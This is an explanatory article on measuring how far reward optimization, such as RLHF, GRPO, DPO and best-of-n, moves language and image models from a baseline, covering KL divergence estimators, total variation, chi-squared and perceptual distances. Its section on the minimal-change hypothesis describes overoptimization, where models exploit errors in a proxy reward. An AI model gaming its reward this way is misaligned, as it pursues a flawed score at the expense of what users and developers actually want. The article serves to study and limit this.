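# How far reward optimization moves a generative model's outputs from their baseline, and whether moving less is safer

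## What does it mean for an output to move away from its baseline?

A generative model is a program that produces new text, images or other media after training on a large collection of examples. Reward optimization is any procedure that changes such a model, or the way people draw outputs from it, so that the outputs score higher on a numerical reward. Developers usually apply it once the model already works. The reward often comes from human judgements of which output is better, and this form is called preference tuning.

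Reward optimization can be very effective. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (Liu, He and Li, 2026) reports that one method raised an image model's accuracy at rendering requested text from 59% to 92%. But when He, Ye and colleagues (2025) tuned image models for legible text in much the same way in *GARDO*, they got noisy, unrealistic pictures with blurry backgrounds. Unintended changes that optimization causes, like these, are side effects.

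Measuring or limiting how far reward optimization moves a model's outputs requires a baseline, which is whatever the optimized outputs are compared with. It also requires deciding what kind of movement counts.

### How a model produces an output

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every possible next token given the text so far. The program draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it and repeats. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so for any prompt the model defines a distribution over all possible answers. The answer a user sees is a single draw from that distribution. A number called the seed determines the random choices.

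Most image models start from noise. In a diffusion model, as *Where and How to Perturb* (2025) explains, a network learns to predict the noise that developers have added to real pictures. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at each step. Flow models, which are closely related, train on points on a straight line between a noise array $x_0$ and a real picture $x_1$, given by $x_t = (1-t)x_0 + t x_1$. The network learns the direction $x_1 - x_0$ from noise to picture. To generate an image, the program starts with fresh noise, then repeatedly computes the direction and takes a short step along it. This standard procedure is deterministic, as *UniEdit-Flow* (2025) notes, so the same model produces the same picture when given the same prompt and starting noise.

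### Rewards and the ways of optimizing them

A reward model is a network that assigns a score to an output. To train one, developers show people two outputs for the same prompt and record which they prefer. The standard recipe, which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives step by step, then fits scores $r$ so that

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}.$$

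Two outputs with equal scores have even odds of winning a comparison, and an output that leads by one point has a 73% chance of winning. These odds depend only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to every score doesn't change them. Image developers also use rules to score outputs, such as a program that checks whether the requested objects or letters appear. Both kinds of score are proxy rewards, which approximate what people want.

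Reinforcement learning is the classic way to raise the reward. The model generates outputs, the reward model scores them, and an update to the model's weights makes high-scoring outputs more probable. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) describes this update as the one used in ordinary imitation training, except that the model imitates its own responses, each weighted by its reward. A popular version, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), generates a group of outputs for one prompt and weights each by its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Four answers with rewards 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 get weights of about −1.3, −0.4, 0.4 and 1.3, so the update pushes the model towards the better two and away from the others. A deterministic flow model makes no random choices during generation that training could reinforce, so Flow-GRPO, the image version that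 Liu and colleagues survey, adds fresh noise at each step during training.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected outputs, without a separate reward model. It widens the gap in probability between the two outputs, relative to the gap in a saved earlier copy of the model. Lambert notes that because the objective depends only on this gap, the probability of both outputs can fall, provided the rejected one falls further. The lost probability shifts to other outputs, possibly ones that appear nowhere in the training data. DPO also works for images, with pairs of images in place of pairs of texts.

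Some developers of image models optimize the reward more directly, by backpropagating it. If the reward model is a neural network, they can calculate how changing each pixel would affect the score (the gradient), then carry that calculation back through the generation steps to the image model's weights. This doesn't work with a rule that counts objects, because the rule provides no gradient.

The remaining two methods do not change the weights. Best-of-n sampling generates n outputs and keeps the one with the highest score. Noise optimization searches over the starting noise, which fully determines the image in a flow model. The original model could have produced any image this search finds, but the search may settle on noise that random sampling would almost never draw. Outputs can therefore move away from the baseline even when the model is unchanged. However, these two methods affect only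 the outputs they are applied to, whereas changing the weights can also affect prompts that were not used in tuning.

### Three possible baselines

One possible baseline is the pretrained model, which has only had its initial training on a large body of data. Developers usually fine-tune that model on good examples, such as questions with well-written answers, before they optimize a reward, so another possible baseline is the model just before the reward stage. The third is the user's own material, such as a draft, code or a photograph, if there is any.

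How much an output appears to have changed depends on which of the two models is the baseline. Lambert prompted Meta's large pretrained model Llama 3.1 405B with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It named George W. Bush, then continued into internet gambling law, plant breeders' rights and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a chat model built on it, replied in two sentences. Almost everything about the output has changed from the pretrained baseline. Lambert also compares how a smaller Tülu 3 model explains reinforcement learning from human feedback before and after DPO. Before DPO, it wrote four paragraphs of prose. Afterwards it gave similar information at greater length, in numbered lists with bold labels. With the model before DPO as the baseline, the visible change is mostly in layout and length.

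Suppose a tenant pastes a four-sentence note to a landlord about a broken boiler into a chatbot and asks it to fix the spelling. The chatbot returns a formal letter with a subject line and a demand for repairs within seven days. A pretrained model might have continued the note instead, perhaps with the landlord's reply, so the output has moved very far from that baseline, mostly for the better. If the model just before the reward stage would have returned the same letter without the subject line, the output has barely moved from that second baseline. Measured against the tenant's own note, the letter has moved a long way, and it contains a deadline that the tenant never set. All three measurements are correct, but finding out what reward optimization did requires a comparison with the pre-reward model, while checking whether the tenant got the requested edit requires a comparison with the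 note.

Research on tuning mostly uses the model saved before reward optimization as the baseline, known as the reference model. Developers measure the tuned model's distance from it and often penalize that distance. For example, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured every shift from a language model that had already been fine-tuned on human demonstrations. Distances measured this way therefore leave out any changes from the earlier fine-tuning.

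Even "just before the reward stage" can be ambiguous. The Tülu 3 recipe has a preference stage followed by a short reinforcement learning stage on tasks with checkable answers, so a distance measured across only the last stage would miss the preference tuning. *GARDO* periodically replaces its reference model with a recent copy of the model being tuned. This lets the model keep improving, but it can also end up far from where it began while staying close to its reference throughout.

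### Three kinds of movement

Even with a fixed baseline, movement can mean three things. The first is a shift in the whole distribution, meaning a change in the probabilities of the possible outputs. Researchers usually measure this with KL divergence, the average log-ratio between the probabilities that two models give to outputs sampled from one of them. The second is the change in a single output, which researchers can measure as a paired distance between the outputs from the same prompt and seed before and after tuning. For images, this may be a perceptual distance, which is meant to track how different two images look to people. The third is a loss of variety, which researchers estimate with diversity scores based on how much several outputs for the same prompt differ from each other. A large drop in variety is called diversity collapse.

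A toy model that names a fruit, run with ten seeds, is enough to pull these apart.

| Before tuning | After tuning | Distribution | Same-seed outputs | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds 1–5 apple, 6–10 pear | Seeds 1–5 pear, 6–10 apple | No shift | All ten change | Same |
| Seeds 1–7 apple, 8–10 pear | Seeds 1–3 apple, 4–10 pear | Large shift | Four change | Same |
| Seeds 1–9 apple, 10 pear | All apple | Small shift | One changes | None left |

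In the top row, every seed gives a different fruit than before, but the model as a whole still produces the same fruits in the same proportions. The same could happen in an image model if tuning only changed which starting noise produces which picture. In the middle row, the odds have reversed with no loss of variety, and six seeds in ten give the same fruit as before. In the bottom row, only one output in ten has changed, but pears are gone, which is easy to miss if you look only at averages.

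Variety is not fully independent of the shift from the baseline, because it is a property of the distribution and cannot fall unless the distribution changes. But it can fall a great deal while the shift looks small. The same can happen in a collection of outputs that were already similar. If ten pictures of an apple differ only in camera angle, turning each slightly to the same angle removes all the variety.

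### Why a comparison needs a control

Even without tuning, a model gives different outputs from one run to the next. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026) points out that thousands of valid images can satisfy a single prompt. If the original model generates a harbour at dawn and the tuned model generates one at noon, the tuning may have changed the light, or the two runs may have started from different noise. The same problem applies to Lambert's two Tülu 3 answers, because one sample from each model is not enough to separate the effect of DPO from chance.

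Some noise remains even when scores are averaged over a whole test. The team behind Olmo 3, an open language model, evaluated each of 14 models three times. In the figures Lambert reproduces, the typical standard deviation between runs of the same model was 1.48 points on GPQA, a test of hard science questions, and 0.22 points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. A one-point change after tuning could therefore easily be noise on GPQA, but is less likely to be noise on MMLU.

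The effect of tuning on a deterministic image model can be measured by generating images from the same starting noise before and after tuning. Two runs of the unchanged model would match exactly, so any difference comes from the tuning. This works less well for text, because one different token near the beginning alters the probabilities of everything that follows. Even with the same seed, two answers can diverge after a tiny change in the model. A better control for text is the difference between two baseline answers generated with different seeds. If two baseline answers differ by 0.60 on some scale, and a baseline answer and a tuned answer differ by 0.62, then 0.62 greatly overstates the effect of tuning.

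Training has its own random seeds, which control things like the order of the examples. Lambert advises developers to train several times with different seeds because the resulting models differ meaningfully in quality. Finding out what a training method does therefore requires comparing several runs.

### The minimal-change hypothesis

The argument for keeping outputs close to the baseline is that the reward model is an imperfect proxy for quality. A learned reward model is trained on a finite set of comparisons, and He and colleagues argue that its scores are reliable only for outputs like those. The further optimization goes, the more likely it is to find outputs that score well because the reward model is wrong about them. Gao and colleagues produced this effect in a controlled experiment. They used a large reward model in place of human judgement, trained smaller ones to imitate it,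 and optimized a model against the smaller ones. The large reward model's score rose at first and then fell, while the optimized model moved steadily away from its starting point. Pushing a proxy reward so far that the quality it stands for declines is called overoptimization. According to Lambert, overoptimized language models repeat themselves, switch languages or give wildly wrong answers after plausible-looking mathematics.

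Developers commonly respond by adding a KL penalty, a term in the training objective that penalizes the model's KL divergence from the reference model. Some also use other constraints. *DeepGen 1.0* (2026) reports that constraining only the generation process left its image model prone to gradual drift during long training, so the developers also kept training it on the earlier fine-tuning examples.

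He et al. object that the reference model is usually mediocre, which is why people tune it, and that penalizing all movement away from it also blocks improvements it would never have produced. In their experiments, it was enough to penalize roughly the 10% of samples whose scores looked least trustworthy. If that holds generally, movement causes problems only in particular directions, and total distance is a crude measure of those problems.

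Minimal-change optimization instead fixes the required gain in reward and seeks the smallest departure from the baseline that achieves it. The hypothesis is that, among models or outputs that reach the same reward, those closer to the baseline have fewer side effects and fit better with what the user wanted. The condition of equal reward matters because a model that does not move at all has no side effects but also no benefits. A model can also have few side effects and still fit poorly with what the user wanted. For example, a tuned chatbot might keep every ability of its reference model and still put an unwanted deadline in the tenant's letter.

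## How is the shift measured from the model's probabilities?

The minimal-change hypothesis compares models by how far they have moved from the baseline, so testing it requires a measure of distance. Developers who can read the probabilities that both models give to an output usually use KL divergence. If the tuned model gives an output $y$ the probability $p(y)$ and the reference model gives it $q(y)$, then

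$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{tuned}\,\|\,\text{reference}) = \sum_y p(y)\,\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}.$$

Each term is the log of how many times more likely tuning has made an output, multiplied by the tuned model's probability of producing it. The total is measured in nats if the logarithm is natural. It is zero only if the two distributions are identical, and it has no upper limit.

Suppose a model suggests colours for a front door, choosing red, blue, green or black with probability 0.25 each. After tuning, it chooses red with probability 0.7 and each of the others with probability 0.1. Red is now 2.8 times as likely as before and the others 0.4 times as likely, so the divergence is 0.7 log 2.8 + 0.3 log 0.4, or about 0.45 nats.

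Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, interpret KL divergence as evidence. Suppose someone reads an answer from the tuned model without knowing whether the tuned model or the baseline wrote it. The KL divergence is the log evidence for the tuned model that they gain, on average, from that answer. At 0.45 nats, one answer typically multiplies the odds in favor of the tuned model by about 1.6, and ten answers multiply them by about 90.

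The tuned model's answers are also less varied. One measure of variety is the effective number of answers, which is the exponential of the entropy, $\exp(-\sum_y p(y)\log p(y))$. It is the number of equally likely answers that would be just as unpredictable, and here it falls from 4 to about 2.6.

Suppose a further round of tuning swaps red and blue, so that the model answers blue with probability 0.7 and red with 0.1. The KL divergence from the model that favoured red is about 1.17 nats, but the effective number of answers is still 2.6. This shift is more than twice as large as the earlier one, yet it doesn't reduce variety. Tuning the red-favouring model back to equal probabilities would shift it by 0.43 nats and increase variety. KL divergence therefore can't show whether a model has lost variety.

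### The two directions

Swapping the two models in the formula gives KL(reference‖tuned), which averages over the reference model's outputs instead. The two values can differ enormously because KL(tuned‖reference) is more sensitive to outputs that tuning adds, while KL(reference‖tuned) is more sensitive to outputs that tuning removes. The toy fruit model gave apples nine times in ten and pears once, and after tuning it gave only apples. KL(tuned‖reference) is then the log of 1/0.9, or about 0.11 nats, but KL(reference‖tuned) is infinite because the tuned model never produces pears. If the tuned model instead kept apples and pears in the same proportions but gave a plum 1% of the time, which the reference model never did, KL(tuned‖reference) would be infinite and KL(reference‖tuned) would be about 0.01 nats.

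The choice also depends on which samples are easier to get. *Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (2025) explains that each direction requires samples from a different model. Reinforcement learning usually generates outputs from the tuned model anyway, so KL(tuned‖reference) is convenient. KL(reference‖tuned) suits training on a fixed collection of the reference model's outputs.

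Papers often call the directions "forward" and "reverse", but they don't all use the words in the same way. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025), which tested both directions as predictors of forgetting, calls KL(reference‖tuned) forward and KL(tuned‖reference) reverse. This is the common usage in work on KL penalties. Lambert and *TMPO* (2026), which presents a tuning method for image models, use the same words for the divergence between the tuned model and the target that training aims at. A tuned model can be close to that target and still far from the reference model. Writing out KL(tuned‖reference), with the model that supplies the samples first, avoids the confusion.

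### Estimating KL divergence from samples

Developers estimate the shift by generating some answers with the tuned model, computing the log-ratio of the tuned and baseline models' probabilities for each answer, and taking the average. They use a sample because a language model can write far too many different answers to sum over them all. According to RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, developers watch this average during training because a very large value usually means a bug or a broken model.

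The estimate is unbiased (right on average) but noisy. In the door example, each red answer contributes +1.03 and each other answer −0.92, while the true value is 0.45. The average of ten answers is negative about 5% of the time, although KL divergence can't be negative.

In 2020 John Schulman described a popular alternative, known as k3, to the plain estimator, k1. For each sampled answer, let $r$ be the reference model's probability divided by the tuned model's. Then k1 is $-\log r$ and k3 is $r - 1 - \log r$. Over samples from the tuned model $r$ averages 1, so adding $r - 1$ leaves the average unchanged, but it tends to cancel the noise. In the door example k3 gives 0.39 for red and 0.58 for the others. These values still average 0.45, with about a tenth of k1's spread, and k3 is never negative. A third estimator, k2, is half the square of $\log r$; it is biased and averages 0.50 here.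 *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) notes that OpenAI used k1 to tune InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model, while DeepSeekMath, the model that introduced GRPO, used k3.

However, k3 can be much noisier than k1 when the models are far apart. In *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) tuned the small language model GPT-2 to write positive film reviews, then estimated how far it had moved on 512 prompts. Using one sample per prompt, k1 gave 6.76 nats with a standard deviation of 0.16, while k3 gave 6.28 nats with a standard deviation of 2.54. The tuned model occasionally wrote a negative review to which the reference model assigned a far higher probability, which made $r$ very large. Amini and colleagues attribute k3's low average to numerical instability in computing $r$.

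At each position in a sampled answer, their own estimator replaces the log-ratio of the one token drawn with the exact KL divergence over every token that could have come next, using probabilities the models have already computed. The estimator is unbiased, never negative and never noisier than k1, and it cut the standard deviation to 0.11. When they tuned 18 models with k1 and 18 with the new estimator, those tuned with the new estimator made up 76% of the models with the best trade-offs between reward and KL divergence.

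An accurate estimate of KL divergence can still push training in the wrong direction. Penalizing KL divergence requires its gradient, meaning how it changes with the model's weights. Differentiating an estimator doesn't generally give that gradient, because changing the weights also changes which answers the model samples. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) shows that differentiating k1 gives zero on average, so the penalty only adds noise. Subtracting k1 from the reward gives the correct gradient. GRPO programs usually differentiate k3, which *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) points out gives the gradient of KL(reference‖tuned). A training log can therefore show an estimate of KL(tuned‖reference) while the penalty reduces KL(reference‖tuned).

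Shah and colleagues tested these choices by training two language models on mathematics problems. Subtracting k1 from the reward kept training stable and gave better results in mathematics and on science questions outside the training material. Differentiating k1 made some runs unstable, and subtracting k3 from the reward made training collapse. Differentiating k3 was stable despite its bias. So two teams that both report "a KL penalty of 0.1" may have constrained their models quite differently.

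### Per-token and whole-output values

An answer's probability is the product of its token probabilities, so its log-ratio is the sum of the token log-ratios. The KL divergence over whole answers is therefore the sum of the divergences at each token position, averaged over answers sampled from the tuned model.

A per-token average can make a large shift look negligible. At 0.01 nats per token, a 500-token answer has a total divergence of 5 nats, enough to shift the odds about which model wrote it by a factor of roughly 150. At the same rate, a 1,000-token answer has a total divergence of 10 nats. If tuning makes answers longer, the total can rise while the per-token average stays the same.

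Neither the total divergence nor the per-token average shows where in an answer the change occurred. Suppose tuning changes only how often a model opens a 500-token answer with "Yes" or "No", and the rest follows from the opening exactly as before. If the divergence at the first token is 1 nat, the per-token average is 0.002 nats. Small changes in punctuation that add 0.002 nats at every position would give the same total and average, even though they don't change the model's answer to the question. Reporting the divergence at each position would distinguish the two cases.

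Averaging over prompts can also hide a large shift on a few of them. An average of 1 nat could come from 1 nat on every prompt, or from 100 nats on one prompt in a hundred and no change on the rest.

### Total variation and chi-squared divergence

Total variation is half the sum of the absolute changes in probability, $\frac{1}{2}\sum_y |p(y)-q(y)|$. It runs from 0 to 1 and equals the largest change in the probability of any set of outputs. It is also the smallest share of outputs that can differ when both models use the same seeds. When the toy fruit model went from seven apples and three pears to three apples and seven pears, total variation was 0.4, and four seeds in ten gave a different fruit. The share that differs can also be larger than total variation. When apples and pears traded seeds, outputs changed even though total variation was zero.

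Chi-squared divergence is $\sum_y (p(y)-q(y))^2/q(y)$. Dividing by the reference probability $q(y)$ makes it very sensitive to outputs that used to be rare. If tuning raises an output's probability from one in a million to one in a hundred, that output adds about 0.005 to total variation, 0.09 nats to KL(tuned‖reference) and 100 to chi-squared divergence.

The table applies these measures to the door colours, listed in the order red, blue, green, black.

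| Reference → tuned | KL(tuned‖reference) | KL(reference‖tuned) | Total variation | Chi-squared | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 each → 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 1.08 | 4 → 2.6 |
| 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 → 0.1, 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 | 1.17 | 1.17 | 0.60 | 4.11 | 2.6 → 2.6 |
| 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 → 0.25 each | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.96 | 2.6 → 4 |

By Pinsker's inequality, total variation is at most the square root of half the KL divergence. In the table's first row, this gives a limit of 0.47, close to the actual 0.45. Above 2 nats the limit exceeds 1, the maximum possible total variation, so it no longer rules anything out. *TMPO* uses the inequality to argue that a small KL(target‖tuned) guarantees diversity, because it keeps the probability of every output close to its target. The paper claims that KL(tuned‖target) offers no such guarantee, but total variation is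 the same in both directions, so a small KL(tuned‖target) would give the same limit. The guarantee is also weak for long answers and images, because a KL divergence of 0.01 nats allows a probability to change by up to 0.07, and almost every individual output starts with a far smaller probability than that.

The measures also behave differently over several stages of training. The total variation across two stages is never more than the sum of the total variation for each stage. KL divergence has no such limit. Cohen and colleagues show that two models can each be arbitrarily close to a third while the divergence between them is infinite. So small KL values for preference tuning and for a later reinforcement learning stage don't guarantee a small value across both.

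Despite this, Cohen and colleagues consider total variation a much worse limit on a model's behaviour. A limit of 0.01 would let a model do anything 1% of the time, including things the reference model would almost never do. KL(tuned‖reference), by contrast, penalizes an action more heavily the less likely the reference model is to take it.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, argue for measuring the shift with chi-squared divergence. They assume that the proxy reward correlates with the true reward on the reference model's outputs. The average of any quantity can change by at most its standard deviation under the reference model times the square root of the chi-squared divergence. This bound limits how much a model can gain from the proxy's errors, and they use it to derive a guaranteed minimum improvement in the true reward. In their experiments, including traffic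 control and preference tuning of a language model, chi-squared penalties often achieved a higher true reward than KL penalties and were less sensitive to the penalty's strength.

### Best-of-n sampling

For best-of-n sampling, developers often calculate the KL divergence from a formula instead of estimating it:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{best-of-}n\,\|\,\text{reference}) = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

If all possible outputs are ranked by reward, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, a random output is equally likely to fall anywhere on the scale. The best of n outputs falls at rank $u$ with density $nu^{n-1}$, and averaging the log of that density over best-of-n outputs gives the formula $\log n - (n-1)/n$. This is about 1.84 nats for n = 16 and only about 10 nats for n = 60,000, the largest n that Gao and colleagues used.

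*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) proves that the formula is exact if every output has a different reward and the rewards vary continuously, so that no single value has a positive probability. In the more general cases the proof covers, the formula is an upper bound. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) had already shown that the formula, which many papers treated as exact, can be badly wrong. If a model gives only two answers with equal odds, the true divergence cannot exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula's value grows without limit.

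The door colours are a milder case. Suppose all four colours start at 0.25 and have different rewards. The best of 16 draws is the colour with the highest reward 99% of the time, and the true divergence is about 1.33 nats, not 1.84. Even with a million draws, the divergence couldn't exceed log 4, or 1.39 nats.

Repeated outputs cause the gap between the formula and the true value. Beirami and colleagues prove that this gap is at most $2n(n-1)\delta$, where $\delta$ is the probability of the most likely output. With n = 16 and no output more likely than one in 100,000, the formula is off by less than 0.005 nats. The formula is therefore a good approximation for long answers, but not for one-word answers. At n = 60,000, the bound guarantees comparable accuracy only if every output has a probability below about one in a trillion.

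Mroueh also derives upper bounds for other measures. For best-of-16, total variation is at most 0.78 and chi-squared divergence is at most 7.26. The bound on KL(reference‖best-of-16) is 12.2 nats, compared with 1.84 in the usual direction. It is larger because best-of-16 almost never returns the low-scoring outputs that the reference model often produces.

These values don't fairly measure how hard different methods have optimized. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning took far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling, both to improve the true reward and to overoptimize. Some changes to a model increase the divergence without affecting the reward. Gao and colleagues therefore recommend comparing KL divergence only between runs of the same method.

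### What a KL penalty aims for

Training with a KL penalty maximizes

$$\text{average reward} - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\text{tuned}\,\|\,\text{reference}),$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible distribution is known exactly:

$$p^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,q(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{R(y)}{\beta}\right).$$

Here $R(y)$ is the reward, and dividing by $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the reward is 1 for red and 0 for the other door colours. With $\beta$ at about 0.51, $\exp(1/\beta)$ is 7, so red becomes seven times as likely as each of the others. This gives the tuned model from before, with probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. Halving $\beta$ raises the probability of red to 0.94 and the KL divergence to 1.10 nats.

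The same formula applies to image models, and He and colleagues work out what it implies for pairs of outputs. If two images have the same reward, the optimized model keeps their original odds, so a high-reward image that the reference model rarely produces stays rare compared with a common one that has the same reward. If two images start out equally likely, their new odds depend only on the difference in their rewards, including any error in those rewards. With $\beta$ at 0.1, overrating one image by one point makes it about 22,000 times too likely relative to the other. An output that the reference model could never produce stays impossible, however high its reward.

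Penalizing KL(reference‖tuned) instead leads to a different optimum. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) shows that the objective then splits into one term that trains the model to increase reward and another that trains it to imitate the reference model's outputs. Low-scoring answers keep much more of their probability under this penalty. With the door colours and $\beta$ at 0.1, blue, green and black would each have a probability of about 2.4%, compared with about 0.005% under the usual penalty. The choice of direction can therefore affect how varied the outputs remain, even with the same reward and $\beta$. Real training only approximates either optimum.

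### KL divergence for image models

With text, developers can read off the probability of the finished output. Diffusion and flow models don't provide the probability of a finished image so readily, so developers compare the steps that lead to it. In the noisy version of a flow model that Flow-GRPO uses for training, each step computes an average next state and adds random noise of a fixed size. If the tuned and reference models would move from the same state to averages $\mu_{\text{tuned}}$ and $\mu_{\text{ref}}$, with noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, the KL divergence of that step is

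$$\frac{\|\mu_{\text{tuned}}-\mu_{\text{ref}}\|^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

*Flow-DPPO* (Ping, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) emphasizes that this value is exact and requires only one pass through each model. The log-ratio from a single random step is a much less reliable estimate. For a step whose true divergence is 0.02 nats, the noise in the log-ratio has a standard deviation of 0.2 nats, ten times the divergence itself.

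The KL penalty adds up these values over all the steps, along paths that the tuned model generates. The expected total is the KL divergence between the two models' whole paths from noise to image. For text, the sequence of tokens is the output, so the equivalent sum gives the divergence between outputs. An image model outputs only the last state of the path, so the total may include differences that don't appear in the image.

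As an extreme case, suppose an image is a single brightness value and takes two steps to generate. Each step of the reference model adds noise with a standard deviation of 1 and doesn't change the average. The tuned model adds the same noise, but its first step also raises the brightness by 1 and its second lowers it by 1. Each step contributes 0.5 nats, so the path value is 1 nat. But the two shifts cancel, so the final brightness has the same distribution in both models and the divergence between the finished images is zero.

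The path value is an upper bound on the divergence between the finished images, because discarding information never makes two distributions easier to tell apart. This is the data processing inequality, which Mroueh also uses for best-of-n sampling. A small path value therefore guarantees a small shift in the distribution of images, but a large one may come mostly from differences in the intermediate steps.

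The path value also depends on the noise. Halving $\sigma$ quadruples the divergence for the same gap between the averages. The standard deterministic procedure sets $\sigma$ to zero, so any difference between the two models' steps makes the path value infinite, even if the finished images have hardly changed. Path values from two experiments are therefore comparable only if both used the same steps and the same amount of noise.

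## How is the change measured from the outputs themselves?

Anyone who can generate outputs from both models can compare the outputs directly. KL divergence, by contrast, requires access to the probabilities that both models assign, and it doesn't show what has changed. A direct comparison requires a choice about what counts as a difference. A measure that responds mainly to texture can miss a change of subject, and vice versa.

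### Pairs of images

The simplest measure, pixel distance, subtracts one image from the other pixel by pixel, squares the differences and adds them up. If a picture of a brick wall shifts sideways by half a brick, the pixel distance is large, although the wall looks the same. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (Zhang, Isola and colleagues, 2018) points out that blurring an image makes it look very different to people but produces only a small pixel distance.

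They introduced LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity), which compares what an image-recognition network computes from each picture. Every layer of the network produces a list of numbers, called features, for each position in the image. LPIPS scales each list to length 1, subtracts the lists at matching positions and combines the results:

$$\mathrm{LPIPS}(a,b)=\sum_l \frac{1}{N_l}\sum_{p}\left\|w_l\odot\left(f_{l,p}(a)-f_{l,p}(b)\right)\right\|^2.$$

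Here $f_{l,p}(a)$ is the scaled list for image $a$ at position $p$ of layer $l$, $N_l$ is the number of positions in that layer, and the weights $w_l$ multiply each feature to set how much it counts. The result is 0 for identical images and grows as they become more different.

Zhang and colleagues tested how well such distances match human judgment by showing people a small patch of an image with two distorted copies and asking which copy was closer to the original. Two people agreed 73.9% of the time on average. Pixel distance matched a person's choice 63.2% of the time, and three recognition networks without fitted weights matched it 67% to 69% of the time. The best network closed about half the gap between pixel distance and human agreement. Fitting the weights to human choices added at most 1.5 percentage points on the outputs of real image-processing programs.

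The patches were only 64 pixels square because the researchers wanted judgements of low-level detail rather than subject matter. LPIPS is therefore better supported as a measure of texture, noise and sharpness than of composition. It also compares features position by position, so moving a cat from the left of a picture to the right can produce a large distance.

In *DreamSim*, Fu, Tamir and colleagues (2023) built a distance that responds to layout, pose and content, which they found earlier measures miss. They generated sets of three images that varied in features such as pose, perspective and the number of items, and asked people which of two was more similar to the third. According to *Not Every Image is Worth a Thousand Words* (2024), they then tuned existing networks on about 20,000 of these judgements. The tuned networks turn each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents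 the whole picture. DreamSim is the cosine distance between two embeddings, or 1 minus the cosine of the angle between them, so it is 0 when they point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. Because this single number compares whole pictures, a small but important change, such as one wrong letter on a shop sign, may barely affect it.

Researchers also measure the cosine distance between two images' embeddings, using either of two general-purpose networks, CLIP or DINO. CLIP learned to match images with captions, so its distance mostly reflects things that captions mention and may be small when only the brushwork or lighting changes. DINO learned from images without captions and tends to retain more visual detail. Neither network learned from human judgements of similarity, so the distance may not match how different two images look.

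The same distance can also mean different things for different models. Harrington, Koepke and colleagues (2026), in *It's Never Too Late*, generated four images per prompt from several unmodified image models, changing only the seed. The average distance between two images for the same prompt was 0.64 by LPIPS and 0.25 by DreamSim for SDXL-Turbo, and 0.47 and 0.18 for PixArt-α. An LPIPS distance of 0.5 between images from before and after tuning would therefore be about as large as the change from a new seed in PixArt-α, but smaller than the change from a new seed in SDXL-Turbo.

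### Pairs of texts

Token edit distance is the smallest number of token insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other. Dividing it by the length of the longer text makes long and short answers comparable. Edit distance measures changes in wording precisely, but it can be a very poor measure of changes in meaning. In this example, each word counts as one token.

| Compared with "Take the tablet with food" | Edits | Meaning |
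|---|---|---|
| "Take the tablet without food" | 1 | Opposite |
| "Swallow the pill during a meal" | 5 | Same |

Edit distance is more useful when the exact wording matters, as in proofreading or code. If the smallest correct change is known, an evaluator can count only the edits beyond it.

Sentence-embedding distance is better at detecting paraphrases. A network turns each text into an embedding, and the measure is again the cosine distance between the embeddings. But "with food" and "without food" share a topic and almost all their words, so their embeddings may be close too. Embedding distance is therefore a weak test for semantic drift that consists of a missing "not", a changed date or a wrong dose.

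Entailment classifiers address this problem. Given two sentences, they estimate the probabilities that the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, subtract the probability of contradiction from that of implication, average the result over both orders of the sentences, and subtract that average from 1. The score is near 0 if the sentences imply each other, near 1 if they are unrelated and up to 2 if they contradict each other. If a classifier gave the two tablet instructions a 95% chance of contradiction and a 2% chance of implication in both orders, they would score 1.93.

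Karouzos and colleagues score several answers from one model this way, but the same calculation can compare an answer from before tuning with one from after. Because the classifier was trained on single sentences, they pair the sentences of two answers by position. An extra opening sentence such as "Great question!" misaligns every sentence after it, so two answers with the same content can look unrelated.

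### Whole sets of images

Paired distances don't show whether the whole distribution has shifted. For images, researchers often measure that with the Fréchet inception distance (FID). A network computes features for every image in two sets. FID then summarizes each set by the mean $\mu$ of its features and their covariance $\Sigma$, which records how the features vary together:

$$\mathrm{FID}=\|\mu_1-\mu_2\|^2+\mathrm{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right).$$

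Developers usually judge quality by comparing generated images with real photographs, but they can measure the effect of tuning by comparing the tuned model's images with the reference model's. Kernel inception distance (KID) uses the same kind of image features as Fréchet inception distance (FID), but compares the average similarity of images across the two sets with the average similarity within each set. KID has a standard unbiased estimator, while FID tends to be too high for small sets. Harrington and colleagues considered FID unreliable even with 2,212 generated images.

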